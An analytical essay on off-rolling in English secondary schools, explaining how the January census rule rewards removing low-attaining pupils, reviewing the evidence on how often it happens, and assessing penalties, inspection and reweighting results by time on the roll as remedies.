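# Off-rolling in English schools: removing pupils to raise exam results, as a case of Goodhart's law

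## What off-rolling is and how the counting rule rewards it

Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, defines off-rolling as removing a pupil from a school's register (its roll), without a permanent exclusion, when the removal mainly serves the school's interests rather than the pupil's. There is no legal definition. Ofsted inspector Owen (2019) added in *What is off-rolling, and how does Ofsted look at it on inspection?* that it includes pressuring parents to take a child away. Most of the concern is about the two years before GCSEs, the exams taken in England at about 16. A pupil who leaves the roll early enough does not count in the results that the government publishes for that school.

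Pupils leave schools for many other reasons. Families move house, or a place comes up at a nearer school. Permanent exclusion is formal expulsion on disciplinary grounds. The head teacher notifies the parents, the exclusion goes on record, and the parents can ask an independent panel to review it. In a managed move, the pupil transfers to another school by agreement, often to avoid an exclusion. Parents also have the right to educate a child at home. Some pupils stay on their own school's roll while attending alternative provision, meaning units outside mainstream schooling that take many excluded children. Ofsted does not object to any of these when the school follows the guidance and nobody has pressured the family.

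That last condition matters because a freely chosen withdrawal and a coerced one can produce the same entry in the register. Owen calls it a clear case of off-rolling when a school presses a family to withdraw a child to avoid an exclusion. A reader of the article asked about a less clear case, in which a school candidly warns parents that exclusion is a risk and does all it can to keep the child, but the parents move the child anyway. Ofsted replied that a move without coercion is not off-rolling, but that a school must never use the threat of exclusion to influence parents to remove their child.

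### What the law forbids

Some off-rolling is clearly unlawful. Long and Danechi (2019), in *Off-rolling in English schools*, a briefing for members of Parliament, noted that a school may not exclude a pupil for a non-disciplinary reason, which rules out excluding one for poor exam prospects. Unofficial exclusion is also illegal, even if the parents agree to it, as the children's minister Nadhim Zahawi told MPs in July 2018. Regulations of 2024 also limit the grounds for deleting a pupil's name from a school's register. The Department for Education repeats that limit in *2026 KS4 June checking exercise* (2026), its guidance to schools on checking their exam data ("KS4", or key stage 4, is the stage of schooling that ends with GCSEs).

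A withdrawal to home education, by contrast, can be lawful on paper while the school's pressure behind it goes unrecorded. Ofsted calls off-rolling unacceptable in these cases too, because exclusion has a process to test whether it is justified and off-rolling skips it. A family that signs a withdrawal letter never reaches a review panel. In 2017/18, 39% of panel decisions recommended or directed that the school reconsider the exclusion (Long and Danechi). This figure doesn't estimate how many exclusions are unsound, because families who ask for a review are a selected group.

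### What a school has riding on its results

Each year the Department for Education publishes league tables, officially called performance tables, with several figures for every secondary school. One is the share of pupils who reach grade 5 or above in both English and maths. Another, Attainment 8, averages pupils' total points across eight qualifications, with maths and usually English counting double.

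Progress 8 starts from the same points and adjusts for pupils' test results at age 11. In a worked example from the Department for Education's *Secondary accountability measures* (2025), a pupil earns 40.5 points, while pupils across the country with the same age-11 results averaged 37.27. Dividing the difference by ten gives the pupil a score of +0.32. The school's Progress 8 score is the mean of its pupils' scores. A pupil with a score of −1 has done about one grade worse per subject than the average pupil with the same age-11 results.

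Parents use these figures to choose schools, and a school's funding depends heavily on how many pupils it attracts. Inspectors start from them when they discuss achievement with school leaders. A bad inspection can lead to intervention. Under the Department for Education's *Support and intervention in schools guidance*, schools are eligible if they are in "special measures", need "significant improvement", or are "stuck" after repeated weak inspections. In the Department's *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension* (2026), ministers proposed a more direct link, with compulsory support for secondary schools whose Attainment 8 average fell below 35. Dyson (2026) reports in *Low-attaining schools won't be forced into RISE scheme* that the support will now be voluntary. The Department also tells users of the data not to draw conclusions from a single figure, and its regional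 directors do not base decisions on one year's results alone. The figures therefore put pressure on schools mostly through parents and inspectors, and seldom through an automatic trigger.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. Most people now quote Goodhart's law in a broader form, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school judged on its average exam results can raise that average by teaching better, but also by changing which pupils it covers.

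### Who counts

In the 2026 league tables, a state school's results include every pupil who was on its roll in Year 11, the GCSE year, on 15 January 2026, the day of the January census. The exams began on 7 May. The results exclude a pupil who left on 14 January, even after four and a half years at the school, but generally include one who left on 16 January. FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data, described the same rule in January 2017, so the incentive has existed since at least then.

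Keeping a weak pupil on the roll but out of the exam hall does not help the school, since the pupil still counts and scores zero for each empty subject slot. Nor can a school plead the pupil's difficulties. Every June schools may ask the Department to take particular pupils out of their figures, and the Department for Education rejects requests that rest on non-attendance, special educational needs or a short illness. It does consider these:

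- The pupil was permanently excluded, or left for home education, before census day but still appeared on the roll. The Department turns down any request where the exclusion or withdrawal came after that day.
- The school took in a pupil whom another state school had permanently excluded since 1 September 2024.
- The pupil moved to another school. That school must ask to add the pupil to its own figures, and it must be one whose GCSE results the Department publishes.
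- The pupil left England for good before the exams, or went missing from education and could not be traced after joint enquiries by the school and the local authority.
- The pupil first joined an English school on or after 1 September 2023, from a country where English is not an official language, and has another first language.

Further categories cover death, grave illness, imprisonment and serious social-care or police involvement. The first entry in the list is the important one for off-rolling, because it makes 15 January a deadline. An exclusion or a withdrawal to home education removes a pupil's results from the school's figures only if it happens before that day. After that, the school can remove the results only under one of the other categories, such as a move to a school that agrees to count the pupil. Otherwise it does better to keep the pupil and teach for the exam.

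A school might try to get round the census by holding a pupil back, so that the pupil is in Year 10 rather than Year 11 on census day. The Department for Education uses "add-backs" to prevent this. If a school asked in June 2025 to have a pupil's year group changed from Year 11 to Year 10, the Department put the pupil into the school's 2026 figures, even if the pupil had since left the roll. The older post by FFT Education Datalab describes add-backs more broadly, as covering any pupil who reaches 16 before Year 11, and doesn't mention a request by the school. The Department may still add back more pupils than its official account describes, since from 2026 a school can ask it to remove an added-back pupil whose year group the school never asked to change. The Department's examples of suitable evidence are an exclusion letter or notice that the pupil has left the roll.

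### The arithmetic of a removal

Suppose a year group has n pupils with an average score of m, and k of them, who average x, leave before the census. The total falls from nm to nm − kx and the number of pupils from n to n − k. The average therefore rises by

k(m − x) / (n − k).

Removing low-scoring pupils can raise a school's results without any pupil learning more. If a hypothetical school has 180 pupils with an average Progress 8 score of exactly zero and removes ten who each score −2.5, its score rises by 25/170, or about 0.15. If 108 of the 180 would pass, removing ten who would have failed raises the pass rate from 60% to 63.5% (108 out of 170).

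The effect of a 0.15 gain depends on the school's starting score. In 2024 the Department for Education sorted schools into bands, and a school was "above average" only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay above zero. For a year group of this size, the interval extends about 0.21 either side of the score. A school at +0.10 would count as average, and losing the same ten pupils would raise it to +0.25 and into the "above average" band. A school at zero would rise to +0.15 and still count as average. In February 2026 the Department proposed to drop the intervals and band schools by rank alone. A small gain could then move any school near a boundary into a higher band.

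Since 2018 the Department for Education has also limited how far one pupil can lower a school's Progress 8 average. The limit depends on the pupil's results at age 11 and ranged from about −2.7 to −4.3 in 2024, so it doesn't affect the ten pupils in the earlier example. In an extreme example from the Department, a pupil in a year group of 142 earns no points and scores −7.32, which the limit changes to −3.69. By the formula above, losing that pupil would raise the school's average by 0.05 without the limit and by 0.03 with it, so the limit roughly halves the reward but doesn't remove it.

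Schools have no current Progress 8 score to raise. The Department for Education did not publish the measure for 2024/25 or 2025/26 because the government cancelled the age-11 tests in 2020 and 2021 during the pandemic, leaving those year groups without a starting point for measuring progress. Progress 8 is due back for 2026/27, but its later design is open again as part of the Department's consultation *Education for all* (2026), which began on 30 November. The Department has dropped its measures of the English Baccalaureate, a set of academic subjects. It has kept Attainment 8 and the share of pupils with grade 5 in English and maths, and the same formula applies to both.

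The gap does change which pupils a school gains by losing. Under Progress 8, a child who arrives at secondary school far behind and leaves about as far behind scores close to zero, so losing that child barely moves an average school's figure. Attainment 8 doesn't adjust for pupils' starting points. In provisional figures for 2025, pupils with the lowest results at age 11 averaged about 16 points and those with the highest about 82. A school that keeps its lowest starters therefore scores lower in the tables than it would without them, even if it teaches them as well as any other school does. If 180 pupils average 34.5 points and ten of them, who average 10 points, leave, the school's average rises to 35.9, which would have cleared the threshold of 35 in the RISE proposal.

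Even when Progress 8 is available, it only partly protects such pupils. About 15% of all pupils, and 33% of those with low results at age 11, take too few qualifications to fill the eight slots. Empty slots count as zero, which the Department for Education acknowledges makes a negative score much more likely.

### Routes off the roll

If a pupil is off a school's roll by census day, the school's gain is the same wherever the pupil goes next, though the destination matters a great deal to everyone else. The table covers departures before census day and assumes that the pupil stays at the new destination.

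| Route | School left behind | Receiving school |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change of school, or managed move | Pupil does not count | Pupil counts in full |
| Permanent exclusion, then a place at another mainstream school | Pupil does not count | School can ask to leave the pupil out |
| Home education | Pupil does not count | None; the pupil appears in no school's figures |
| Alternative provision, with the pupil off the old school's roll | Pupil does not count | No published results |
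| Alternative provision, with the pupil registered at both | Pupil counts in full | No published results |

Two rows of the table differ only in how the pupil is registered. A pupil in alternative provision may sit in the same classroom and take the same exams either way, but counts in the old school's published results if dual registered and in no school's published results otherwise. Owen points out that the statutory guidance expects dual registration for pupils who attend alternative provision.

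The first two rows show an odder contrast. A school that admits a permanently excluded pupil can have that pupil's results left out of its score, a concession meant to stop schools from turning such pupils away. The Department's list of removal categories has no equivalent for a managed move. That route is gentler on the child, since it leaves no expulsion on their record, but their results count in full for the receiving school. If ten pupils with Progress 8 scores of −2.5 join a year group of 180 that averages zero, the school's score drops by about 0.13. Long and Danechi report that staff in alternative provision told researchers for the Department in 2018 that mainstream schools were reluctant to take pupils back in the GCSE years because they feared the effect on Progress 8. These staff see the refusals first-hand when they try to place pupils, but they have to infer the reasons.

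Home education is the only route in the table that does not require another institution to accept the child. It also removes the child's result from the league tables, whereas a transfer to another mainstream school moves the result to that school.

### Other reasons to remove a pupil

A school may want a pupil gone for reasons unrelated to league tables, most obviously disruptive behaviour, but also cost, especially if the pupil needs a lot of support. Justin Cooke of the charity Ambitious about Autism told MPs in October 2018 that a school with a specially funded unit receives £10,000 for a place and keeps the money if the pupil leaves halfway through the year. Zahawi described schools that "brush away" children with special needs towards whichever neighbouring school is known for looking after them well.

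Another motive is to avoid a recorded exclusion. Many parents do not want one on their child's record, and a withdrawal spares the school the formal procedure and a possible review. In a 2019 report that Long and Danechi quote, the Children's Commissioner for England said she had heard anecdotal reports of schools keeping ready-made letters at reception, declaring a decision to home educate, for parents to sign when things got difficult. She had also met parents who had signed up to home education without realising it.

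All of these removals are off-rolling by Ofsted's definition if the school acts mainly in its own interest, and it can have several motives at once. A pupil who disrupts lessons, needs expensive support and is often absent is likely to do badly in exams, so removing the pupil for any of those reasons also raises the school's average exam result.

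## How much off-rolling the data show

Nobody has measured off-rolling directly. Schools do not have to record why a pupil leaves the roll, so researchers can count departures but have to infer who wanted the pupil to leave. FFT Education Datalab, which has been publishing counts of such departures since 2017, thinks it is impossible to quantify off-rolling from data alone, and that only a small minority of head teachers would be inclined to do it.

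### Pupils who disappear from the state system

Schools report their rolls to the Department for Education every October, January and May. These returns feed the National Pupil Database, which lets researchers follow an anonymous pupil from school to school. In June 2018 FFT Education Datalab used the database to trace the 553,000 pupils who finished Year 11 in 2017 after spending some time at a mainstream secondary school. More than 22,000 of them had left state education and not come back. The number was about 20,000 in each of the three previous year groups, even though the year groups were shrinking.

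Almost 3,000 of the 22,000 took exams at mainstream independent schools, and others had results elsewhere. But about 15,400 either had no GCSE or equivalent result or had one that didn't count towards any school's results. Datalab estimated from migration and death statistics that 50% to 60% of these pupils had emigrated, moved to another part of the UK or died. That left 6,200 to 7,700 who were probably still in England. At most one in 150 of them had a grade 4 or higher in both English and maths. For the next year group, the corresponding estimate in FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left 2019, part two* (2019) was 6,700 to 9,200, or 1.2% to 1.7% of the pupils it followed.

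The true amount of off-rolling could be above or below this range. The range includes children whose parents freely chose home education and never entered them for exams, but leaves out any pupil whom a school pushed into another mainstream school or into state alternative provision. It also depends heavily on the emigration estimate, and the ranges for the two years overlap, so the apparent increase is uncertain.

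FFT Education Datalab (2018) also tracked, over a longer period, the share of Year 10 pupils who were missing from the league tables a year later. That share fell from 2006 to 2013 and then rose, but in 2017 it was still lower than in 2006. The rise began before Progress 8 became the main measure in 2016, so it is hard to blame Progress 8 alone. Datalab had also expected pupils with no counted results to have different age-11 results after the change of measure than before it, but found no large difference.

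### Schools that lose unusually many pupils

Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2018) focused on the last year before the exams. Over 19,000 pupils, or 4% of those in Year 10 in January 2016, were not in Year 11 at the same school a year later. About half did not reappear at another state school. Around 30% of the leavers had special educational needs, compared with 13% of all pupils.

Some pupils are more likely than others to leave a school, so a school that takes many of them is likely to lose more pupils, whatever its intentions. To account for this, Ofsted built a statistical model that estimates the proportion of pupils each school would normally lose, given their sex, their age-11 results, and how many had special educational needs or received free school meals (a sign of low family income). Of the 2,900 schools that lost at least one pupil, 810 lost five or more, 560 lost significantly more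 than the model predicted, and about 300 did so two years running.

If schools in general push out pupils with special needs, the adjustment makes those losses look normal. The model can therefore pick out a school that differs from similar schools, but not a practice that similar schools share.

A year later, Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2019) listed about 340 schools. These were 11% of secondary schools but accounted for 22% of about 20,000 leavers, an average of 13 pupils per school. Sixty per cent of the schools on the first list were also on the second. Some overlap was inevitable because both lists use the same middle year of data, so this is weaker evidence of a persistent habit than it first appears.

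Between September 2018 and June 2019, Ofsted inspected around 100 schools with high pupil movement, and five of the published reports referred directly to off-rolling. In many other cases, inspectors heard ordinary explanations, such as families leaving the area or pupils transferring to a nearby school that specialised in engineering. A high number of leavers therefore seems to be weak evidence of off-rolling. But inspectors can miss off-rolling if the pressure on a family was never put in writing.

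### Exits without a visible family reason

The Education Policy Institute, a research organisation, tried to separate family moves from the rest, with sponsorship from the National Education Union. In a working paper of April 2019, Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson followed three year groups of about 600,000 pupils each, who took their GCSEs in 2011, 2014 and 2017. They flagged every case between Year 7 and Year 11 in which a pupil left a school between one census and the next. After setting aside permanent exclusions and routine transfers, such as from a middle school to an upper school, they removed the exits that a family had probably caused:

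- The pupil changed home address at the same time as changing school.
- The pupil moved to a special school, or to a school with a higher Ofsted grade.
- The pupil was in care, and either an adoption or a change of legal status coincided with the move.
- The pupil left the English state system after joining it late, which suggested a migrant background, or while living near the Welsh or Scottish border.
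- The pupil had a parent in the armed forces or came from a Gypsy, Roma or Traveller family.

They called every remaining exit "unexplained", whether the pupil moved to another school or disappeared from the records. In the 2011 year group, 7.8% of pupils had at least one unexplained exit, compared with 7.2% in the 2014 group and 8.1% in the 2017 group. For the 2017 group, 330 schools (6% of the total) had 30 or more unexplained exits each and together accounted for 23% of all such exits.

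After a consultation, the estimates rose to 10.1% for 2017 and 9.0% for 2014. Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson (2019) attribute the increase mainly to two changes in method. They stopped assuming that families had chosen any move to a higher-rated school, partly because a school already rated "outstanding" could never benefit from that assumption. They also stopped treating every late entrant who left the system as an emigrant, and excluded only as many of these exits as local migration figures could explain. Another change lowered the estimates by allowing families a term's delay between moving house and changing school.

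The revision added about 12,000 pupils to the 2017 count and raised the figure by two percentage points, with no change in what schools did. The increase from 2014 to 2017 is only about one point, but it appears under either method, so it is better established than the level.

The government replied that "unexplained pupil exits is not the same as off-rolling" and that the increase was small, Schools Week reported. It was right about the distinction, which Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson accept. Their count of unexplained exits includes children whose parents moved them because of bullying, got them a place from a waiting list or paid for a private school. It also includes managed moves, which they estimate at 12.8% of the total, probably an underestimate. But it misses any pupil whom a school pushed out in the same term that the family moved house.

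### The latest counts

In June 2025 FFT Education Datalab published figures for the 609,000 pupils who were in Year 7 in January 2020. By the end of Year 11, 46,000 of them had left mainstream state schools. Datalab traced 22,000 to destinations outside that sector but could not trace the other 24,000, who would include emigrants. Another 44,000 had moved to a different mainstream school, and 85% of the year group finished at the school where they started. At 24 schools, Year 11 was more than a quarter smaller than Year 7 had been, though some of these schools are close to specialist schools that admit pupils at 14.

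The nearest earlier equivalents to the 24,000 are the 15,400 and 16,700 pupils with no counted results in the 2017 and 2018 year groups. Datalab selected its pupils differently each time, so the difference between these figures is not an exact measure of any increase. Whittaker's *Far more children 'missing' from school than DfE estimates, says EPI* describes a later study in which the Education Policy Institute compared registrations with family doctors and with schools. It also found an increase, with the number of 15-year-olds not in school doubling from about 25,000 in 2017 to about 50,000 in 2023. Off-rolling could have contributed, but so could growth in home education that parents wanted, and the study did not establish the cause.

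Also in 2025, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, and The Difference, an education charity, estimated that ten children make an "invisible" move for every one permanently excluded. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Absence and suspensions in schools two-thirds higher than pre-pandemic*, the ten include managed moves as well as off-rolling. The ratio is plausible, since the Education Policy Institute's revised counts for the 2017 year group give about 14 unexplained exits for each permanent exclusion. But the estimate has the same limitation, because it counts moves missing from national records, whether or not a school forced them.

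Official statistics do not show how much off-rolling occurs either. Data collection for the Department for Education's *Children missing education* became mandatory in autumn 2024, but the figures leave out children receiving a suitable education at home. Schools may have pressed some of those families to withdraw their children.

### Who leaves

The studies agree that vulnerable pupils leave more often. In the 2017 year group, where 10.1% of all pupils had an unexplained exit, Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson found these rates:

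| Pupils who had ever... | Share with an unexplained exit |
|---|---|
| had a permanent exclusion | 36.2% |
| been in care | 29.8% |
| had identified social, emotional or mental health needs | 27.0% |
| had a temporary exclusion | 24.8% |
| had special educational needs of any kind | 15.7% |
| been eligible for free school meals | 15.6% |

Persistent absentees were also at high risk, at 24.6%. Pupils with low results at age 11 were much closer to the average, at 14.1%. That could still fit with schools removing pupils to raise their results, because a school's Progress 8 score benefits from losing pupils who do badly for their starting point, and poor attendance or a history of exclusion may predict that better than an old test score. But behaviour, unmet needs and family instability would produce much the same pattern even if schools ignored league tables, so the profile of the leavers cannot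 show why they left.

### What teachers report

Teachers sometimes know of off-rolling that the registers don't show. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,018 teachers for Ofsted in February and March 2019, and 24% said they knew of off-rolling at a school where they worked or had worked (*Exploring the issue of off-rolling*, 2019). The 24% includes 15% who had known of it only at a previous school, 8% who knew of it at their current school but weren't involved, and 1% who had taken part at their current school. About half of all the teachers surveyed chose a high league-table position as the main reason schools do it.

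Teachers with experience of off-rolling answered differently when YouGov asked about an actual case and allowed several reasons. Persistent bad behaviour was the most common reason, at 57%, followed by league tables at 41% and avoiding a recorded exclusion at 33%. Only 21% said the school itself had given low attainment as a reason.

The survey is good evidence that off-rolling happens and that teachers in many schools recognise it, but it cannot show how many pupils are off-rolled. Several teachers may remember the same child, and a case from a teacher's previous school could be decades old. About half of the weighted sample taught in primary schools, which have no GCSE results to protect. Only 54% of teachers picked the correct definition of off-rolling and no other.

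Teachers' views on motive are even weaker evidence. In interviews, classroom teachers said that senior staff never told them a pupil had been off-rolled. They inferred it, for instance when a low-attaining pupil left abruptly after a request for evidence of bad behaviour. More usefully, one secondary teacher said that pupils who behaved as badly as those who had gone, or worse, stayed at the school if they were doing well academically. One teacher's recollection proves little, so a study of motive would need to make this comparison on a large scale.

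Interviewees also tended to think that struggling schools in deprived areas were the most likely to off-roll. But Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson found that the most disadvantaged fifth of schools accounted for 14% of unexplained exits in the 2017 year group, a smaller share than any other fifth except the least disadvantaged. These are shares of unexplained exits, not rates per pupil, so differences in school size may explain part of the result.

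### Whether exits bunch before the January census

If league tables influence when pupils leave, departures should increase just before the Year 11 census and fall afterwards. The termly counts that Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson published for the 2017 year group allow a check:

| Type of exit | October to January, Year 10 | October to January, Year 11 | January to May, Year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
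| Unexplained, destination unknown | 2,329 | 4,226 | 1,624 |
| Unexplained, to another school | 2,123 | 1,759 | 310 |
| Attributed to the family | 2,000 | 895 | 329 |
| Permanent exclusion | 634 | 641 | 229 |

Families generally avoid changing schools during the GCSE years, and exits attributed to families fell by more than half between the autumn of Year 10 and the autumn of Year 11. Unexplained exits to unknown destinations rose by 81% over the same period, after rising by only 22% the year before. In the 2014 year group, the rise from Year 10 to Year 11 had been 51%, so the peak became sharper.

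This peak is the best evidence in the national data that the census date affects who stays on the roll, and the authors concluded that some deliberate gaming "seems likely". The peak may also have other causes. Parents may give up on school as the exams approach, and some pupils aged 14 to 16 study at further education colleges, which the records do not cover. A school may also respond to the counting rule without pushing anyone out, by using the weeks before the most important census to delete pupils who stopped attending long before.

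The peak is also fairly small. There would have been about 1,900 fewer of these exits if they had stayed at their Year 10 level, or about 1,400 fewer if they had kept growing by 22%. That excess is around 0.2% to 0.3% of the year group, and some of those exits had innocent reasons. It does not include earlier off-rolling, and teachers told YouGov that schools also remove pupils in Year 9, before GCSE courses start.

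A much rarer pattern is harder to explain innocently. FFT Education Datalab's *The curious case of the Year 11 summer returners* (2019) identified Year 11 pupils who were on a school's roll in the autumn, on no mainstream state school's roll at the January census, and back at the same school by the summer. There were only 520 in two years, but 16 schools accounted for 150 of them. The same schools had fewer than six such cases in Year 10. Nearly half of the 150 appear to have scored zero on Attainment 8. Datalab acknowledges that administrative errors may be to blame, and at two of the schools the pupils were still included in the league tables.

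### Formal exclusions and the discipline explanation

Schools record the dates of permanent exclusions, so these can be used to test whether schools time removals around the January census, although permanent exclusions are not themselves off-rolling. *Autonomous Schools and Strategic Pupil Exclusion* (Machin and Sandi, 2018, later published in the *Economic Journal*) examined exclusions from 2001/02 to 2014/15. Almost 80% of those in Year 11 took place before the census, compared with well under half in every earlier year group. About 10% of the pupils excluded before the census sat their exams at the excluding school, compared with nearly 70% of those excluded after it.

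Year 11 finishes early, which explains some of this. But if exclusions were spread evenly from September to the start of exams in May, only a little over half would fall before the census. Concern for the child might also make a head teacher hesitate to expel them a few weeks before GCSEs.

Machin and Sandi mainly wanted to know whether exclusions explained the improved results of academies, which are state schools outside local authority control. They compared schools that became academies before 2010, most of them previously weak and disorderly, with similar schools that converted later. They followed pupils who had enrolled before conversion, so as not to confuse its effect with that of a change in intake. Conversion raised a pupil's chance of a pre-census exclusion in Year 11 by 0.28 percentage points and raised GCSE results by 0.104 standard deviations.

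They then recalculated the results as if the excluded pupils had stayed and scored zero. The gain dropped only to 0.103. It became statistically insignificant only when they also assumed that the excluded pupils would have lowered everyone else's results by an implausible amount. The pupils academies excluded had age-11 results no worse than those of pupils excluded elsewhere. Academies also excluded more pupils after the census, when there was less to gain. And the academies whose exclusions rose most were not the ones whose results improved most. Machin and Sandi concluded that the extra exclusions came from strict discipline rather than an attempt to manipulate scores.

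This is strong evidence that formal exclusions did not produce the academies' gains. It is weaker evidence about motive, because a school can try to improve its figures and gain very little. An extra 0.28% of pupils is about half a pupil in a year group of 180. The comparison also cancels out anything that academies and other schools do alike, so it does not explain the general surge in exclusions before the census.

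Machin and Sandi's study provides even less evidence about pupils who leave without being excluded. In the 2017 year group, these departures were about 14 times as common as permanent exclusions, so they could affect results much more. A school trying to protect its league-table position would also have good reason to prefer these less formal routes. The study's data end in 2014/15, before Progress 8 became the main measure, and no study has yet applied its tests to unexplained exits.

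## Attempts to remove the incentive

A school gains from removing a pupil because the pupil's results drop out of its average. The government can charge schools for removing pupils, send inspectors to look for removals, or calculate the average differently so that schools gain less. Ministers tried charging schools in November 2000.

### A penalty for exclusions

In that month's league tables, the government added permanently excluded pupils back into the figures of the schools that had excluded them in the previous two years. Officials described this as "a penalty", the education magazine Tes reported in *Rewards for schools that take in excluded* (2000). A school that took in an excluded pupil got credit for any exams the pupil passed, but did not have to include them in its year group. Ministers wanted excluded teenagers to have the chance to sit exams. They also wanted expulsions to fall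 from about 12,300 to 8,000 by 2002 (Tes, *League standings rest on exclusions*).

The penalty fell on 1,546 schools, which had excluded 3,006 pupils, or about two each. For most of these schools it must have been small. If 108 of 180 pupils pass, adding two who fail lowers the pass rate from 60% to 59.3%. The reward went to only 306 schools, which had admitted 371 excluded pupils. Tes could not account for the other 2,635, though some would have been in pupil referral units (a type of alternative provision), at further education colleges or receiving tuition at home.

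Head teachers objected anyway. John Dunford of the Secondary Heads Association complained to the schools minister that the penalty contradicted the government's recent decision to relax its limits on exclusion. Annette Vaux, acting head of a college in Bury St Edmunds, told Tes that ministers claimed to support schools that excluded pupils for good reason and then penalised those schools in the tables. Parents could not allow for the change because the tables did not mark the schools it affected.

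A week after the tables came out, the Education Secretary, David Blunkett, conceded that the measure "may have served its purpose" and promised a review. Henry's *U-turn on league tables welcomed* reported that the government would drop it. The 2026 rules contain no such penalty, although they still let a school leave out of its results a pupil whom another school has recently excluded. Ministers retreated so quickly that there is almost no evidence of whether a penalty would have reduced exclusions.

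Even with more time, the penalty would also have missed cases where a school talked a parent into withdrawing a child, because it applied only to permanent exclusions, which schools have to record. Under the current rule, an exclusion and a coerced withdrawal before the January census have the same effect on a school's results. Penalising only exclusions therefore gives schools a reason to prefer withdrawals, and could increase off-rolling. Unexplained exits far outnumber permanent exclusions, so such a penalty also misses most of the departures that might concern ministers.

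Edward Timpson, a former children's minister, revived the idea in May 2019 in his review of exclusions for the government. He recommended that schools stay responsible for the pupils they exclude and accountable for those pupils' results. The government agreed in principle and promised to consult on the details, but the league tables still do not work that way. Unlike a flat penalty, Timpson's proposal would give schools a reason to find excluded pupils a good place. But if it covered only formal exclusions, it would leave the same gap as the penalty of 2000.

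### Inspection

Inspectors can look for pupils who left a school without being recorded as excluded. In 2017 Ofsted told its inspectors to be alert to off-rolling. From September 2019, inspectors who found it could judge a school's leadership "inadequate". If inspectors are likely to find out, the risk of that judgement gives a head teacher good reason not to off-roll pupils for a gain of 0.15 in Progress 8.

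Inspectors may not detect off-rolling. Few of Ofsted's earlier reports on schools with high pupil movement mentioned it, and when a school has pressured parents to remove a child, the only document on file may be a letter in which the parents choose home education. The threat of inspection gives schools a reason to obtain such letters as well as to stop off-rolling.

Head teachers also worried that the crackdown would push schools towards formal exclusion. Ofsted holds that exclusion is legitimate when a school follows the rules and that, unlike off-rolling, it can be reviewed. Formal exclusion therefore protects the family's rights better, though it leaves the child with an exclusion on record. The league-table incentive remains, because a school gains just as much from excluding a pupil as from off-rolling one.

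Inspection makes off-rolling a pupil riskier and exclusion relatively attractive, while a penalty on exclusions makes off-rolling relatively attractive. Used together, each measure might deter the practice that the other encourages, but the school would still score higher without the pupil.

Since November 2025, Ofsted inspectors have graded schools on inclusion as a separate area, which gives a school some credit for serving pupils who need a lot of support. But inspectors also grade achievement, and the same pupils may lower that grade.

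### Counting pupils by time on the roll

The third approach is to stop treating the January census as all or nothing. Reweighting counts each pupil in proportion to the time spent at the school. In the version that FFT Education Datalab tested in June 2025, the period runs from the autumn of Year 7 to the spring of Year 11, which makes 14 terms. A pupil who is on the roll for t of them gets a weight of t/14, and the school's score is the weighted average

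Σ(weight × pupil's score) / Σ(weight).

A pupil who starts in Year 7 and leaves after the autumn term of Year 9 has attended the school for seven terms and counts as half a pupil. The other half can count towards another school.

The table shows the effect on the hypothetical school from earlier, which has 180 pupils, an average Progress 8 score of zero and ten pupils who each score −2.5. It assumes that these ten would get the same results wherever they went and that everyone else stays for all 14 terms.

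| When the ten pupils leave | Weight of each | Score under the current rule | Score after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between the October and January censuses of Year 11 | 13/14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| After the autumn term of Year 9 | 7/14 | +0.15 | +0.07 |
| At the end of Year 7 | 3/14 | +0.15 | +0.11 |

Reweighting almost eliminates the reward for removing a pupil just before the Year 11 census, when unexplained exits to unknown destinations peaked in the 2017 year group. It reduces the reward for early removals much less. A school that loses the ten pupils at the end of Year 7 keeps about three-quarters of the gain.

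The weighting also reduces the drop in score for a school that takes pupils in. If ten such pupils arrived by managed move at the start of Year 11, each would have a weight of 2/14, and together they would lower a similar school's score by 0.02, compared with 0.13 under the current rule. A penalty on schools that exclude pupils does not reduce this drop when a pupil transfers by agreement.

Reweighting can make a very large difference to a few schools' results. When Datalab reweighted results from 2014, one school's pass rate fell from 61% to 44%. If all the pupils in that school's final year group had been there throughout and none of the leavers passed, the leavers would together have to count as much as 39 full-time pupils for every 100 who stayed to the end. The figure might be lower if many of the school's successful pupils had arrived late, since reweighting reduces their contribution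 too.

### Datalab's three options

Datalab's work in 2025 was a response to the Who's Losing Learning Coalition, a campaign that had called for the league tables to take account of all pupil moves. FFT Education Datalab set out three options, any of which the government could publish next to the existing measures:

- Publish figures on how many pupils join and leave each school.
- Calculate results for the pupils who started Year 7 at the school, wherever they finished.
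- Reweight the results by terms on the roll.

Publishing figures on pupil movement is the mildest option. It leaves the exam average unchanged and relies on readers to ask why pupils left. Ofsted's inspections showed that pupils often leave for innocent reasons, so a school with many leavers could be judged unfairly because of its location. A school that off-rolls only a few pupils might not stand out.

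If schools are judged on the results of all pupils who start there in Year 7, they no longer gain by losing a pupil later, because that pupil's results still count for the first school. Datalab recalculated Progress 8 for 2023/24 on this basis at 3,134 mainstream schools. The new score was within 0.1 of the published one at over 2,100 schools. At ten schools it was at least 0.5 lower, which is half a grade per subject, and at 22 schools it was 0.5 higher.

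The drawback is that a child who leaves after a single term counts in full in the results of a school that has barely taught them. A child who joins in Year 8 doesn't count in the new school's results, so league tables no longer give that school a reason to refuse the child, but they don't give it a reason to teach the child well either. Schools would also have more to gain from influencing who starts in Year 7.

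Reweighting avoids the extremes. Datalab included all 666,000 pupils who had appeared at a school at least once in the period, and their weights added up to 613,000. Reweighting changed the score by no more than 0.1 at 2,420 schools (77%) and lowered it by 0.5 or more at only six. Those six may have lost many pupils who went on to do badly, or gained many who made good progress, so a large fall isn't proof of off-rolling. Datalab considers figures on pupil movement crucial to interpreting the reweighted scores.

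The change would barely affect most schools, which is a better argument for making it than for calling it unnecessary. A shift of less than 0.1 can still move a school into a different performance band, and the schools that would lose most are those where it matters most which pupils left.

### Objections to counting leavers

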